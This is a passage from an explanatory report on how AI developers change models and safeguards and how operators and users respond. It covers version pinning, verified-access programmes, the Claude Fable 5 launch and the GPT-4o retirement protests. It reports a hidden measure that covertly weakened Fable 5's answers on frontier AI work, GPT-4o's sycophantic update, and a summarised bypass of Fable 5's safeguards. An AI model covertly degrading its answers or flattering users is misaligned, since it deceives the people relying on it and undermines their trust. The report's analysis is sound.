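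Version pinning reduces this risk. The engineer specifies an exact, dated version of the model in her code, and the developer promises not to change that version. An undated name, which often ends in "latest", refers to whichever version the developer currently offers under that name. Pinning lets her test a new version before she switches to it.

Pinning only helps if the developer offers a dated version of the model an engineer wants. In March 2025 OpenAI gave outside engineers the version of GPT-4o then used in ChatGPT, under the name chatgpt-4o-latest, and said it planned to bring the improvements to a dated version. Wu reports that OpenAI removed chatgpt-4o-latest in February 2026 without having released a dated version of it. The newest GPT-4o version that engineers could pin was from November 2024, so anyone who had adapted a product to the model's later behaviour had to start again.

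Pinning a model doesn't necessarily pin its safeguards, because a safety classifier is a separate system. Anthropic relaxed Fable 5's biology safeguards in August 2026 without renaming the model, and a developer could tighten a classifier in the same way. Engineers who want stable behaviour therefore need notice of changes to safeguards as well as to models.

### Lessons from retired programming interfaces

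Software companies have been retiring programming interfaces, the sets of commands through which one program uses another, for decades. The usual advice is to first mark a command as deprecated, meaning that it still works but will be removed later. In 2020 Jerin Yasmin and colleagues analysed 2,224 specifications for 1,368 web services and found serious problems in how their owners deprecated features. The researchers recommended that owners provide timely warnings and information about alternatives.

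Many deprecation warnings don't name a replacement. In 2018 Gleison Brito and colleagues examined 622 software projects written in Java and 229 in C#. The typical Java project named a replacement for about 67% of its deprecated elements, and the typical C# project for about 78%. Even a good warning may have little effect. Anand Sawant, Romain Robbes and Alberto Bacchelli studied more than 25,000 projects that used popular Java libraries and found that most of those affected by a deprecation didn't react to it.

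Engineers can often safely ignore a warning about a library, because a project can keep its old copy for years. But a model that runs on the developer's computers stops working for everyone on the day the developer switches it off. Replacing a model is also harder than replacing a command, because a new model may answer the same question differently, while a new command usually does the same job as the old one. A useful migration guide therefore has to explain which instructions need rewriting and which subjects the new model refuses, and the engineer still has to test the model on her own product.

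The Brazilian engineer with the tutoring app wanted a month of real questions to test a new safety classifier, so nine days' notice would be too short for her. But if a developer discovered that a model was helping people make poisons, giving customers three months' notice of the fix would leave the public exposed in the meantime. A contract could promise long notice for ordinary changes and allow immediate changes in an emergency, if it defined an emergency and required the developer to explain afterwards why it had declared one.

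### Refusals that software can recognise

Software that uses an AI model needs a signal when the model refuses a request, whereas a person can read the refusal and rephrase the question. Anthropic's interface reports a refusal in a field called "stop_reason", but the response still carries the code 200, which on the web means that a request succeeded. Software that checks only for error codes will treat the refusal as a normal answer and might, for example, save an empty summary in a patient's file.

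A fallback can be harder to notice because the program still gets an answer, but from a different model. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 · Claude Mythos 5.1* advises researchers to record the exact model, the time and any fallback for each request, and to repeat analyses that matter. Otherwise, a laboratory that compares 500 molecules might not realise that a weaker model had assessed 40 of them.

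When software makes many requests to finish one job, even a low rate of wrongful interruptions can disrupt many jobs. Suppose, for illustration, that a job takes 40 requests and a safeguard wrongly interrupts 0.5% of them. If the interruptions are independent, the chance of at least one during the job is 1 − 0.995⁴⁰, or about 18%. If the error rate falls by 60%, to 0.2%, the chance drops to about 8%. Anthropic reported a 60% reduction in false positives from its cybersecurity safeguards when it launched Fable 5.1 in September 2026. Its announcement, *Made with Fable 5.1*, describes the new model as a response to customers' complaints about price, data retention and safeguards.

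### Operators answer for the developer's decisions

If the pharmacy chain's AI assistant stops answering questions about drug interactions, customers will complain to the pharmacy. The compliance officer will then have to explain a decision he didn't make and may not understand.

Trust also passes along this chain of companies. Agathe Balayn and colleagues studied people who build and use language models in real organisations, and found trust relationships that laboratory studies of users and chatbots overlook. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, 2025) summarises the work as showing that trust extends from the model's developer to downstream companies and their users, and depends on each person's propensity to trust and on how they use the model. Balayn and colleagues warned that these relationships can also lead people to rely on untrustworthy models.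 A customer may trust the assistant because she trusts the pharmacy, while the pharmacy trusts the model because many other companies use it, and perhaps none of them has tested it.

A pharmacy that handles refusals badly might also lower its customers' opinion of the model. Pessianzadeh and colleagues analysed 197,618 Reddit posts about generative AI and found that personal experience was the most common reason people gave for trusting or distrusting it. The analysis covered only people who post on Reddit and relied on AI models to classify most of the posts. Human annotators often disagreed about how to classify the sample used to develop the method.

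### Contracts and continuity

A contract can shift some of the cost of a change to the developer, as the compliance officer's penalty clause did. It protects the customer less when the developer didn't choose the change either. In June 2026, US government restrictions led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. DIGIT reports that the restrictions came after Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic noted that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities.

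Anthropic restored access in stages. After government approval on 26 June, a group of US organisations got Mythos 5 back, while other partners in the US and abroad had to wait. Fable 5 returned later for customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft's cloud services. An operator's access could therefore depend on its country and on the company that sold it the model.

A penalty clause can't make a developer defy a government order, and many contracts excuse both sides in such cases. A second supplier gives an operator more practical protection, as long as the operator has already tested that supplier's model. The pharmacy chain would have to maintain two sets of instructions and run its safety checks on both models, which a small operator might not be able to afford.

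### Who may read the customer's data?

Many business customers struggled to accept Fable 5's 30-day data retention even though they agreed with its purpose. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that attackers can split a job into many tasks across several sessions and accounts. A system that checks each request and immediately discards it would miss the pattern. Monitoring over time can also reveal that someone has stolen a customer's login details.

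A bank or law firm that lets another company hold its data may have to notify every client and change contracts. Rules may also restrict who can see legally privileged documents or drug safety reports. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that the main obstacle was who reviewed the data, since these firms already had their own trained and authorised staff.

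In response, Anthropic announced in September 2026 that it would let customers keep the data in their own cloud storage under their own encryption keys. Its automated systems scan recent traffic for signs of serious misuse and send warnings to the customer's staff, so no Anthropic employee has to read the data. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but customers pay for the storage. It promised eligible customers an exemption from retention on Fable models until the system was ready. OpenAI had introduced a similar arrangement in August, according to The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models*.

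More than 100 customers helped with the design, including every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Their objections changed the product. But Help Net Security points out that they were a self-selected group of large buyers, so their approval is weak evidence that the system suits a ten-person clinic.

The new arrangement also gives customers more of the safety work, so members of the public would have to trust a customer such as a bank as well as Anthropic. A bank has strong reason to act on a warning about a stolen password, but less reason to investigate one about its most profitable trader.

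### Proof in exchange for looser safeguards

Some customers need what the safeguards block. A security firm has to write attack code to test a client's network, and a vaccine laboratory may need to grow the virus its vaccine targets. Developers offer such customers verified access. A customer proves its identity and purpose, usually accepts monitoring, and gets looser safeguards in return. The developer, in turn, has to trust the customer not to misuse the model.

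Loosening safeguards for verified customers can make sense statistically. In the earlier example, 1 request in 10,000 was harmful and about 1 in 100 of the classifier's flags was correct. If verification reduces harmful requests to 1 in a million, only about 1 in 10,000 flags is correct, and nearly all the blocking disrupts legitimate work. However, an account with looser safeguards is more valuable to a thief, so developers also have to care about how well customers protect their accounts.

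Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access for security work, which the company introduced on 6 October.

| | Defense | Red Team | Specialized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking security flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack tools | Authorised attack tests on critical systems, such as power grids |
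| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though demand has caused delays | None |

Individuals need a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their registration details and confirm that they meet security requirements, such as replacing the keys to their accounts at least every seven days. For Red Team access, they also need background checks on staff and evidence of skill or professional standing. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized access together with the US government.

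Even approved customers may not use the models for extortion or the mass destruction of data. Safeguards also still wrongly block some permitted work. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Most customers in the programme must let Anthropic retain their data, though some with an existing exemption can keep that exemption for internal work.

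Verification can be quick. A security researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) was blocked one morning in the spring, after the first version of the programme opened, and approved that afternoon. This single case doesn't show how often applications fail. The same article reports that on 30 April OpenAI restricted its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to verified defenders through its own programme, Trusted Access for Cyber.

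### Access for biologists

Biologists had to wait longer. Researchers were angry when Fable 5 launched because it rerouted their questions, and after the August update it still sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. In August, the company enrolled the first participants in an access programme developed with the US government, according to its *Expanding support for scientists*.

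The Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to Claude models, including the Mythos class, with more permissive biology safeguards. IntuitionLabs described it in September as invitation-only. By November, researchers could apply, but Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says the model itself is available only to vetted organisations.

How much verification helps depends on the user's work. Mythos 5.2 and the public Fable 5.2 differ only in their safeguards. On a test of scientific computing tasks, Mythos scored 75.3% and Fable 74.6%, so a physicist would probably gain little from looser safeguards. A virologist might not be able to use the model at all without them.

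OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research* lists approved uses such as vaccine development, genomics and supervised teaching. Customers declare whether they have channels for reporting misconduct and basic controls against misuse by insiders. OpenAI says in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that it considers only select institutions that already have service agreements with it. It also admits that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for legitimate researchers.

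### Who is left out?

These conditions favour established organisations. A new security firm without a recognised accreditation must have been registered as a business for at least a year and have two testers with professional certificates to get Red Team access. Independent researchers can get only Defense access, however skilled they are. Companies also need separate approval before using the looser safeguards to serve customers, and Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers write their own requests to the model.

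Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that such programmes let AI companies influence which defenders get the best tools. A security firm that loses a client because its rival has access to a stronger model may suspect favouritism, particularly since Anthropic moved existing members of Project Glasswing, its partnership with selected companies, to the Specialized level. Justin Beals, founder of the security firm Strike Graph, warns in Techzine's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 200 organizations* that access could also make the chosen organisations attractive targets for attackers.

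Published criteria help a rejected applicant see whether she failed a rule that applies to everyone. Anthropic also lets applicants try again after seven days, which gives them a chance to correct mistakes or provide better evidence. But Anthropic judges the second application too, so an applicant who thinks it misjudged her first one has to hope it decides differently.

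## What does the Claude Fable 5 launch show about hidden and visible safeguards?

For up to three days in June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 could give engineers deliberately weakened answers without notifying them. The model also had much broader safeguards that did notify users. Because Anthropic introduced both on the same day, the launch allows a rough comparison of how people react to hidden and visible restrictions.

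### What Anthropic disclosed, and where

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. In its launch announcement, Anthropic described classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means using one model's answers to train a competing model. When a classifier flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user saw a notice saying so.

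The announcement was meant to discuss each of Fable 5's new safeguards, but it omitted one. Page 13 of the 319-page system card described a restriction on developing the most advanced, or "frontier", language models. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the passage the next day, before Anthropic replaced it. If someone asked for help with the systems that train large models, or with designing AI chips, Fable 5 would give a worse answer than it could, without notifying the user. Anthropic named three possible methods: altering the request before the model read it, adjusting the model's internal calculations, and retraining a small part of the model.

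Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Zvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a further assurance that Claude would "still respond helpfully to user requests". But an engineer who had paid for the best available model might not have considered a deliberately worse answer helpful.

Anthropic said it worried that Fable 5 would speed up AI development, and in particular that it would help other developers build models as risky as Anthropic's own without equally good safeguards. It admitted it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but a technical limit would also restrict those most willing to break the terms.

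### How often the visible safeguards interrupted people

Press reports disagree about how often the visible safeguards triggered. Silicon Canals quotes Anthropic as saying that they triggered "in more than 95% of sessions". According to the launch announcement, they triggered in less than 5% of sessions, and more than 95% involved no fallback. Silicon Canals seems to have mixed up the two figures. Fortune (2026) reports them correctly.

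The average is low because most people weren't asking about biology or hacking. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* collects outside testers' experiences, and Anthropic's system card adds a figure from a coding test. The table compares these rates, which measure different things.

| Measured by | What they counted | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Ordinary sessions, in early data | Under 5% |
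| Artificial Analysis | Tasks in a set of ten mixed tests | About 8% |
| Anthropic | Attempts at coding tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 20.9% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks for AI agents | About 35% |
| Vals AI | Biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

Test questions are harder and more scientific than most people's requests, so the higher figures are consistent with the 5%. But a biologist's experience in June was probably closer to the bottom row than the top one. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 93% on a test of graduate-level science when Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions, and 56% when Vals AI counted every refusal as a failure.

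The classifiers flagged some plainly harmless messages. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that "What is protein?" triggered a switch to Opus 4.8 the day after launch, though the same question soon got a normal answer. According to Silicon Canals, a researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling found the classifier firing in sessions where the only typed message was "Hello". A later Anthropic help page, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, suggests a possible cause. The classifiers also check stored memory, files and search results, so they can react to text the user never typed.

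Outsiders could count these mistakes because every fallback left a trace, although in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, testers had to search a separate log to find it. A covertly weakened answer would have left no trace, and Anthropic would have counted its session as one without a fallback because no other model took over.

### "Secret sabotage"

Nathan Lambert, who researches openly available models, made the most detailed objection in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. He accepted that Anthropic was entitled to restrict cybersecurity and biology questions openly, even if the filters frustrated people. But he argued that a model that becomes less intelligent without notice is itself misaligned. He said he could no longer trust the best available model in his own profession. He also asked why Anthropic hadn't used a visible classifier for AI research, and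 suspected that the company was protecting its lead.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, was more concerned about the credibility of other safety claims. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes him as saying that the "secret sabotage" policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype to justify monopolies. People who had doubted that argument when Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April now had a new reason to take it seriously.

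Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the non-profit research group Fast.ai, objected that Anthropic was limiting everyone except itself. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports his counter-proposal that the company with the top model should agree not to use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else should have access. Howard claimed that the frontier would then, by definition, not advance. This doesn't quite follow, since a competitor could use the model to catch up and then overtake the leader. But his proposal does separate two motives that Anthropic's policy combined, because a company that only wanted to slow AI down would have reason to limit its own use as well.

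Former staff also criticised the policy. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to develop an AI scientist, pointed out that people who build AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease might receive worse help with the AI part of their work. He thought a visible restriction would also be wrong, because concentrating such capabilities in a few companies slows science and harms humanity.

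These critics were objecting to a policy Anthropic had described. They could hardly have pointed to a particular weakened answer, because nothing would have marked it as weakened.

### The apology and the case for secrecy

On 10 June, a day after the launch, Anthropic apologised for making the wrong trade-off. It said flagged requests about frontier model development would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and software using the model would receive a reason for each refusal. Anthropic kept the restriction, and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the new classifier.

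Anthropic told developers that it chose a hidden safeguard so that it could launch quickly with very few false positives. According to the statement, which Willison (2026) reproduces, a visible safeguard takes longer to build because people can probe it and it has to be robust, while a hidden one can be narrower.

The argument has some merit. Suppose each new wording of a forbidden request has a 2% chance (an invented figure) of getting past a safeguard. Someone who tries 100 wordings then has an 87% chance of finding at least one that works (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). If the safeguard is visible, the first answer without a notice shows them which wording to reuse, whereas if it is hidden, they must work out which of the 100 answers the safeguard didn't weaken. To offset the attacker's advantage, a visible safeguard has to block many harmless requests that resemble the dangerous ones. Anthropic accepted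 this for biology and blocked nearly all biology requests. Equally broad limits on AI development might have interrupted many ordinary programmers, so secrecy would have spared them as well as protecting the company's sales.

Secrecy would have worked less well against a serious competitor, which could run the code it received, measure how fast that code trained a model, and compare the results with those from other tools. Anthropic had also disclosed the measure in its system card, so any laboratory that read the card knew to check. An honest engineer with a small budget would have found it much harder to tell whether the measure had affected her answers.

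A developer can also keep a safeguard's exact trigger secret without hiding its result. Banks don't tell customers what makes a payment look like fraud, but they do say when a payment fails, and they don't quietly send the recipient less money than the customer entered.

After the criticism, Anthropic also cited national security. The spokesperson quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez said the safeguards would keep foreign adversaries from using Claude to optimise their chips. The original passage hadn't mentioned adversaries. The reason may still have been sincere, but it would have been more convincing if Anthropic had given it before the backlash. It also raises the question of why the restriction applied to American academics. One possible answer is that Anthropic couldn't reliably tell where its users came from, which became clear two days later for an unrelated reason.

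By September, according to the help page, frontier model development was among the categories where the classifiers made the fewest false alarms. Anthropic gave no rates, so outsiders can't compare the visible version with the hidden one. But the result fits Anthropic's explanation that it mostly needed time to build a good visible safeguard. If that is right, it could also have avoided the hidden measure by launching later.

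### The suspension from 12 June

On 12 June, two days after the apology, Anthropic received a US export-control order that was unrelated to the hidden measure. The order took effect immediately and barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those in the United States and those who worked for Anthropic. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. *Fable's Return and Fallout* calls this the first time that a government's intervention led to the suspension of general access to a model.

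The Amazon researchers' bypass of Fable 5's safeguards triggered the US government's order to suspend access to the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department issued the order.

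Anthropic replied that the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work. It said the classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, so a bypass can let some of these through without allowing anything dangerous. This is plausible, but it came from the company whose product the government had just restricted, and there was no agreed scale for how serious a bypass is. Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would score a bypass on how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily others could find it.

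The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after Anthropic changed them. According to Anthropic, the center's researchers agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after a 19-day absence. Its new, stricter classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding.

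Some users soon complained that the model had become worse at coding and that basic biology questions were still off limits. Others complained about a cap on how much of their subscription they could use on Fable 5. That cap was about computing capacity and price, so counting all the angry posts from July would overstate opposition to the safeguards.

Anthropic could offer an excuse for the suspension, because the government had forced it to act, but only a justification for the hidden measure, because nobody had made it choose secrecy.

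### Biology in August

Anthropic later explained that it had blocked almost all biology questions at launch because helpful and harmful research are hard to tell apart. The blood-pressure drug captopril, for example, came from research on toxic components of snake venom.

Over the summer the company rewrote the rules that its classifier learns from, asked internal and external experts for comments, and retrained the classifier. On 7 August it announced that biology-related fallbacks had fallen by about 85% in its own tests. If a nursing student had 20 fallbacks a week in June, the same reduction would leave her with three. But a virologist, whose questions still went to a weaker model, might have noticed little change.

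A classifier that had become less sensitive overall could also produce an 85% drop. Anthropic says it verified that the new version would still generally trigger on dangerous requests, but it did not publish how often it does.

*‘Access versus catastrophe’* in The Next Web reported that the over-blocking had meanwhile become a running joke. After the update, one observer said that Fable 5 still refused to explain how babies are made. People mocked the biology filter, but much of the criticism of the hidden measure was about betrayal.

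### Competence, benevolence and integrity

The biology filter mainly raised doubts about Anthropic's competence, because a company that claims to have built one of the world's most capable models looks clumsy when its safeguards catch a harmless question about protein. Anthropic limited the damage by announcing in advance that the filters would catch harmless requests, and then by reducing how many they caught.

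Users had no such way to judge Anthropic's competence with the hidden measure. The company said it had targeted the measure narrowly, but no outsider could check, and users who didn't know about a mistake couldn't report it. Anthropic asks for reports of wrongly blocked requests because they help it narrow its safeguards, and it gave up much of that help by hiding this one. According to the revised system card, early prototypes of the measure made the model fail repeatedly at reasoning. Anthropic investigated this as a possible sign of distress and found no increase in apparent distress in the version it launched.

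The restriction on AI development also gave people more reason to doubt Anthropic's benevolence than the restriction on biology did. Blocking biology questions drove away customers the company wanted, so commercial interest was an unlikely motive. Weakening the model's help with AI development held back possible competitors while Anthropic's own researchers kept the full model, and the company had confidentially filed for a stock market listing about a week earlier. A cautious developer and a greedy one could both have adopted this second restriction, so it was poor evidence of goodwill. Howard's proposal would have been a costly signal, in CSET's terms, because Anthropic would have had to give up its best tool for building the next model.

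The evidence on Anthropic's integrity is mixed. Critics learned of the hidden measure from Anthropic's own system card, and a less honest company could have left it out. When Anthropic revised the card on 11 June, it recorded the change in a list of corrections. But few customers read a 319-page document, and anyone who received a weakened answer would have had every reason to think it was the best the model could do. Goldman also reports that developers had complained earlier in the year about unannounced changes to Claude Code that they said had made it worse, so the hidden measure would have looked to them like a repetition.

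On the day Anthropic revised the system card, Lambert added a note to his article. He praised the quick change but said it didn't fully repair the broken trust. One person's reaction proves little, but it is what the three-factor model would predict, because a notice lets him know what Claude will do from now on without changing his opinion of a company that was willing to leave the notice out.

### Why a measure that affected so little traffic caused so much anger

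The 0.03% figure understates how much the measure mattered to the people it was likely to affect. If nearly all the affected traffic came from 0.1% of organisations, and they used Fable 5 about as much as others did, the measure would have affected around 30% of their requests. If they used it ten times as much, the share would still have been about 3%. Many of the people likely to be affected also work in AI research, read system cards and have large audiences.

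A hidden safeguard also gives users reason to doubt answers it didn't change. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it weakens 10 of the 1,000 answers an engineer receives. Eight of those 10 disappoint her, and so do 99 of the other 990, because models often make mistakes. She suspects sabotage in all 107 disappointing answers but is right about only eight. With visible notices, she would know which 10 requests to take elsewhere and would blame the other 99 disappointing answers on the model's ordinary limits. An engineer whose work the safeguard never affected could have the same suspicions, since she can't know that she is unaffected.

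The launch is limited evidence that people will tolerate heavy restrictions as long as a company is open about them. Lambert's article supports this idea, because he accepted the visible filters and condemned the hidden one. But the biology filter mostly affected students, patients and scientists, while the hidden measure affected people who build AI, and critics suspected a commercial motive only for the hidden measure. If Anthropic had announced the limit on AI development from the start, Howard and Neyshabur would probably still have objected. Willison wanted the company to drop it altogether even after the change.

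The public reaction also came mainly from people who post about AI, and may not represent customers who noticed a fallback but didn't mind and kept using the model. Anthropic reversed the policy within two days, too soon to learn whether any customers would have left over it. A company could isolate the effect of secrecy by hiding biology fallbacks from some randomly chosen users and disclosing them to others, but it could hardly do so without deceiving people again.

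## Why did ChatGPT users resist the changes to GPT-4o?

The protest over Fable 5's hidden safeguard was brief compared with the one by ChatGPT users over GPT-4o, a model many of them regarded as a colleague or a friend. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default for 451 days. When the company replaced it, users campaigned on X under the hashtag #keep4o. OpenAI had some evidence that people were relying on its chatbot in unhealthy ways, but it seldom gave this as the reason for a change.

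### Four changes in ten months

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, and three days later it began restoring the previous version. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and treated the problem mainly as a flaw in the model's personality. On 2 May, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave safety more prominence, explaining that the update had also fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, which raised concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

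Users in a small trial liked the GPT-4o update, while some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users and later called this the wrong decision. It hadn't announced the update because it expected people to notice little difference. It promised to announce future updates, even subtle ones.

On 7 August, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users the same day. It presented the change as a product improvement, since GPT-5 was its most advanced model. During the launch demonstration, Wu reports, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. After protests, the company restored GPT-4o within days for paying customers, and chief executive Sam Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future retirement, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT next month* (2026). OpenAI made the safety argument later, on 26 August. Its *Helping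 people when they need it most* (2025) says GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance and gave over 25% fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies.

OpenAI gave a safety reason for the third change from the start. On 2 September, it said it would send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, one that works through a problem before answering, whichever model the user had selected. On 27 September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system could switch models mid-conversation when the topic was sensitive or emotional. Users who paid for GPT-4o because they liked discussing their feelings with it could therefore be switched to another model during those discussions.

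On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) gave as its reasons that newer models now had the warmth and creative skills users had asked for, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The announcement gave no safety reason. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, however, businesses and universities kept GPT-4o until 3 April in Custom GPTs, the versions of ChatGPT that customers configure for particular tasks.

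OpenAI didn't explicitly cite cost for any of these changes. It came closest when it announced the retirement, saying that retiring models let it focus on the ones most people use. That could refer to staff time, computing power or both.

The 0.1% figure also understates GPT-4o's popularity among people who could still choose it, because it appears to be a share of all users, and only paying customers had regained access in August. If, for illustration, 1 user in 20 paid, about 2% of those with access would have chosen GPT-4o on a given day. ChatGPT already had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so the retirement could have affected several hundred thousand people.

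### Grief and lost choice in August 2025

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts that used the hashtag #Keep4o between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers coded every post for ten kinds of dependence on the model. About 13% of posts showed practical dependence and 27% showed emotional attachment, including 6% that showed both. One user described losing GPT-4o as losing a partner in a creative business. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," wrote another, whose companion on the model was called Rui.

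Fewer than 13% of posts may have shown practical dependence. Only 55 posts, or 3.7%, were in the productivity category. Most of the rest of the 13% apparently came from a category for users who felt the model respected or understood them, which is closer to attachment than to a disrupted workflow.

Lai also examined what turned private grief into public demands, using a computer to search the posts for words about losing a choice and for protest language about rights, such as consent and a say in decisions. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice in any way were 1.85 times as likely to contain rights-based protest as posts that didn't (27.7% against 14.9%). For posts with explicit or coercive wording, the risk ratio was 2.05 (95% confidence interval 1.42 to 2.97). The same wording had no clear association with language about grief and betrayal (risk ratio 1.12, interval 0.64 to 1.96).

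Of the 31 posts with coercive words such as "forced" or "imposed", 52% also used rights-based language. Of the 41 posts that described the lost choice explicitly but less forcefully, 14.6% did, about the same share as in all the remaining posts. This association fits the theory of reactance, but it depends on very few posts.

Ten accounts wrote 28% of the whole sample, so a few users might also have written many of those 31 posts. The word lists missed more than four-fifths of the posts in which human readers saw a loss of choice. People angry enough to write "forced" may also be more likely to write about rights, whatever made them angry.

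### What users asked for over eight months

Wu's August 2026 preprint covers a longer period, with 61,846 original posts from 6,270 accounts, written in 38 languages between August 2025 and March 2026. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model related to GPT-4o, classified the 57,419 posts that were clear enough to interpret. The largest theme was OpenAI's response and trustworthiness, at 15.3% of classified posts, just ahead of experiences with GPT-4o at 14.9%. No theme fitted 23% of the posts.

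Of the posts, 22,879 gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes. Each could count towards two categories.

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
| Conversational style and quality of answers | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28.2% |
| Wider social or ethical value | 25.2% |
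| Personalised help and shared history | 11.4% |
| Other | 1.6% |

A larger group, 27,560 posts, made at least one demand.

| Demand | Share of posts that made a demand |
|---|---|
| OpenAI should explain its decisions and take responsibility for them | 46.3% |
| Restore or keep access to GPT-4o | 42.1% |
| Stop or reverse interventions in the model's behaviour, such as rerouting | 20.8% |
| Give users more control over which model they use | 19.8% |
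| Stop stigmatising GPT-4o's users | 12.9% |
| Respect the rights and welfare of people or AI | 12.2% |
| Provide fair notice and an adequate replacement | 11.6% |
| Preserve the model for the long term or allow independent use | 3.5% |
| Other | 1.4% |
| Compensate users | 1.1% |

Users asked OpenAI to account for itself in more posts than they asked for the model back. They very rarely asked for compensation, and only 2.3% of the classified posts were mainly about alternatives to GPT-4o. Lai suggests that users protested instead of leaving because they couldn't take a companion like Rui to another company if he existed only on GPT-4o.

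The percentages are less certain than their decimal places suggest. Wu worked alone and has so far checked only the machine's coding of reasons, on 200 posts with one human coder. The coding of themes and demands is unchecked, and reclassifying 240 posts could reverse the order of the two largest themes. The average account posted about ten times. People who liked GPT-5 had little reason to use the hashtag, and people who disliked it but said nothing are also missing from the data.

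### The evidence on emotional reliance

OpenAI worries about attachment to a chatbot that comes at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. By that standard, a user who finds GPT-4o comforting after work isn't necessarily at risk, but one who stops seeing friends to talk to it may be. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users in a given week show signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 1.2 million people. OpenAI warns that such rare conversations are hard to detect and that its estimates may change significantly.

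OpenAI also asked mental health clinicians to compare models on difficult conversations that suggested emotional reliance. In a sample of 507, they found 42% fewer undesirable responses from the October 2025 version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. Across all the mental health topics they reviewed, the clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, so what counts as a good response is partly a matter of judgement. OpenAI had defined good behaviour and trained the new model to follow those definitions, so the comparison is stronger evidence that the training worked than that users' lives improved.

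The 42% figure also can't justify the removal of GPT-4o in August, because it describes a later model. OpenAI later ran a separate automated test on difficult conversations involving emotional reliance. The mid-August version of GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted 50% of the time, and the October version 97%. The August replacement may have been safer than GPT-4o, but OpenAI published no GPT-4o score on that test.

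OpenAI and MIT jointly surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and studied 981 for a month. According to MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use might harm people, or people who are already lonely might use ChatGPT more.

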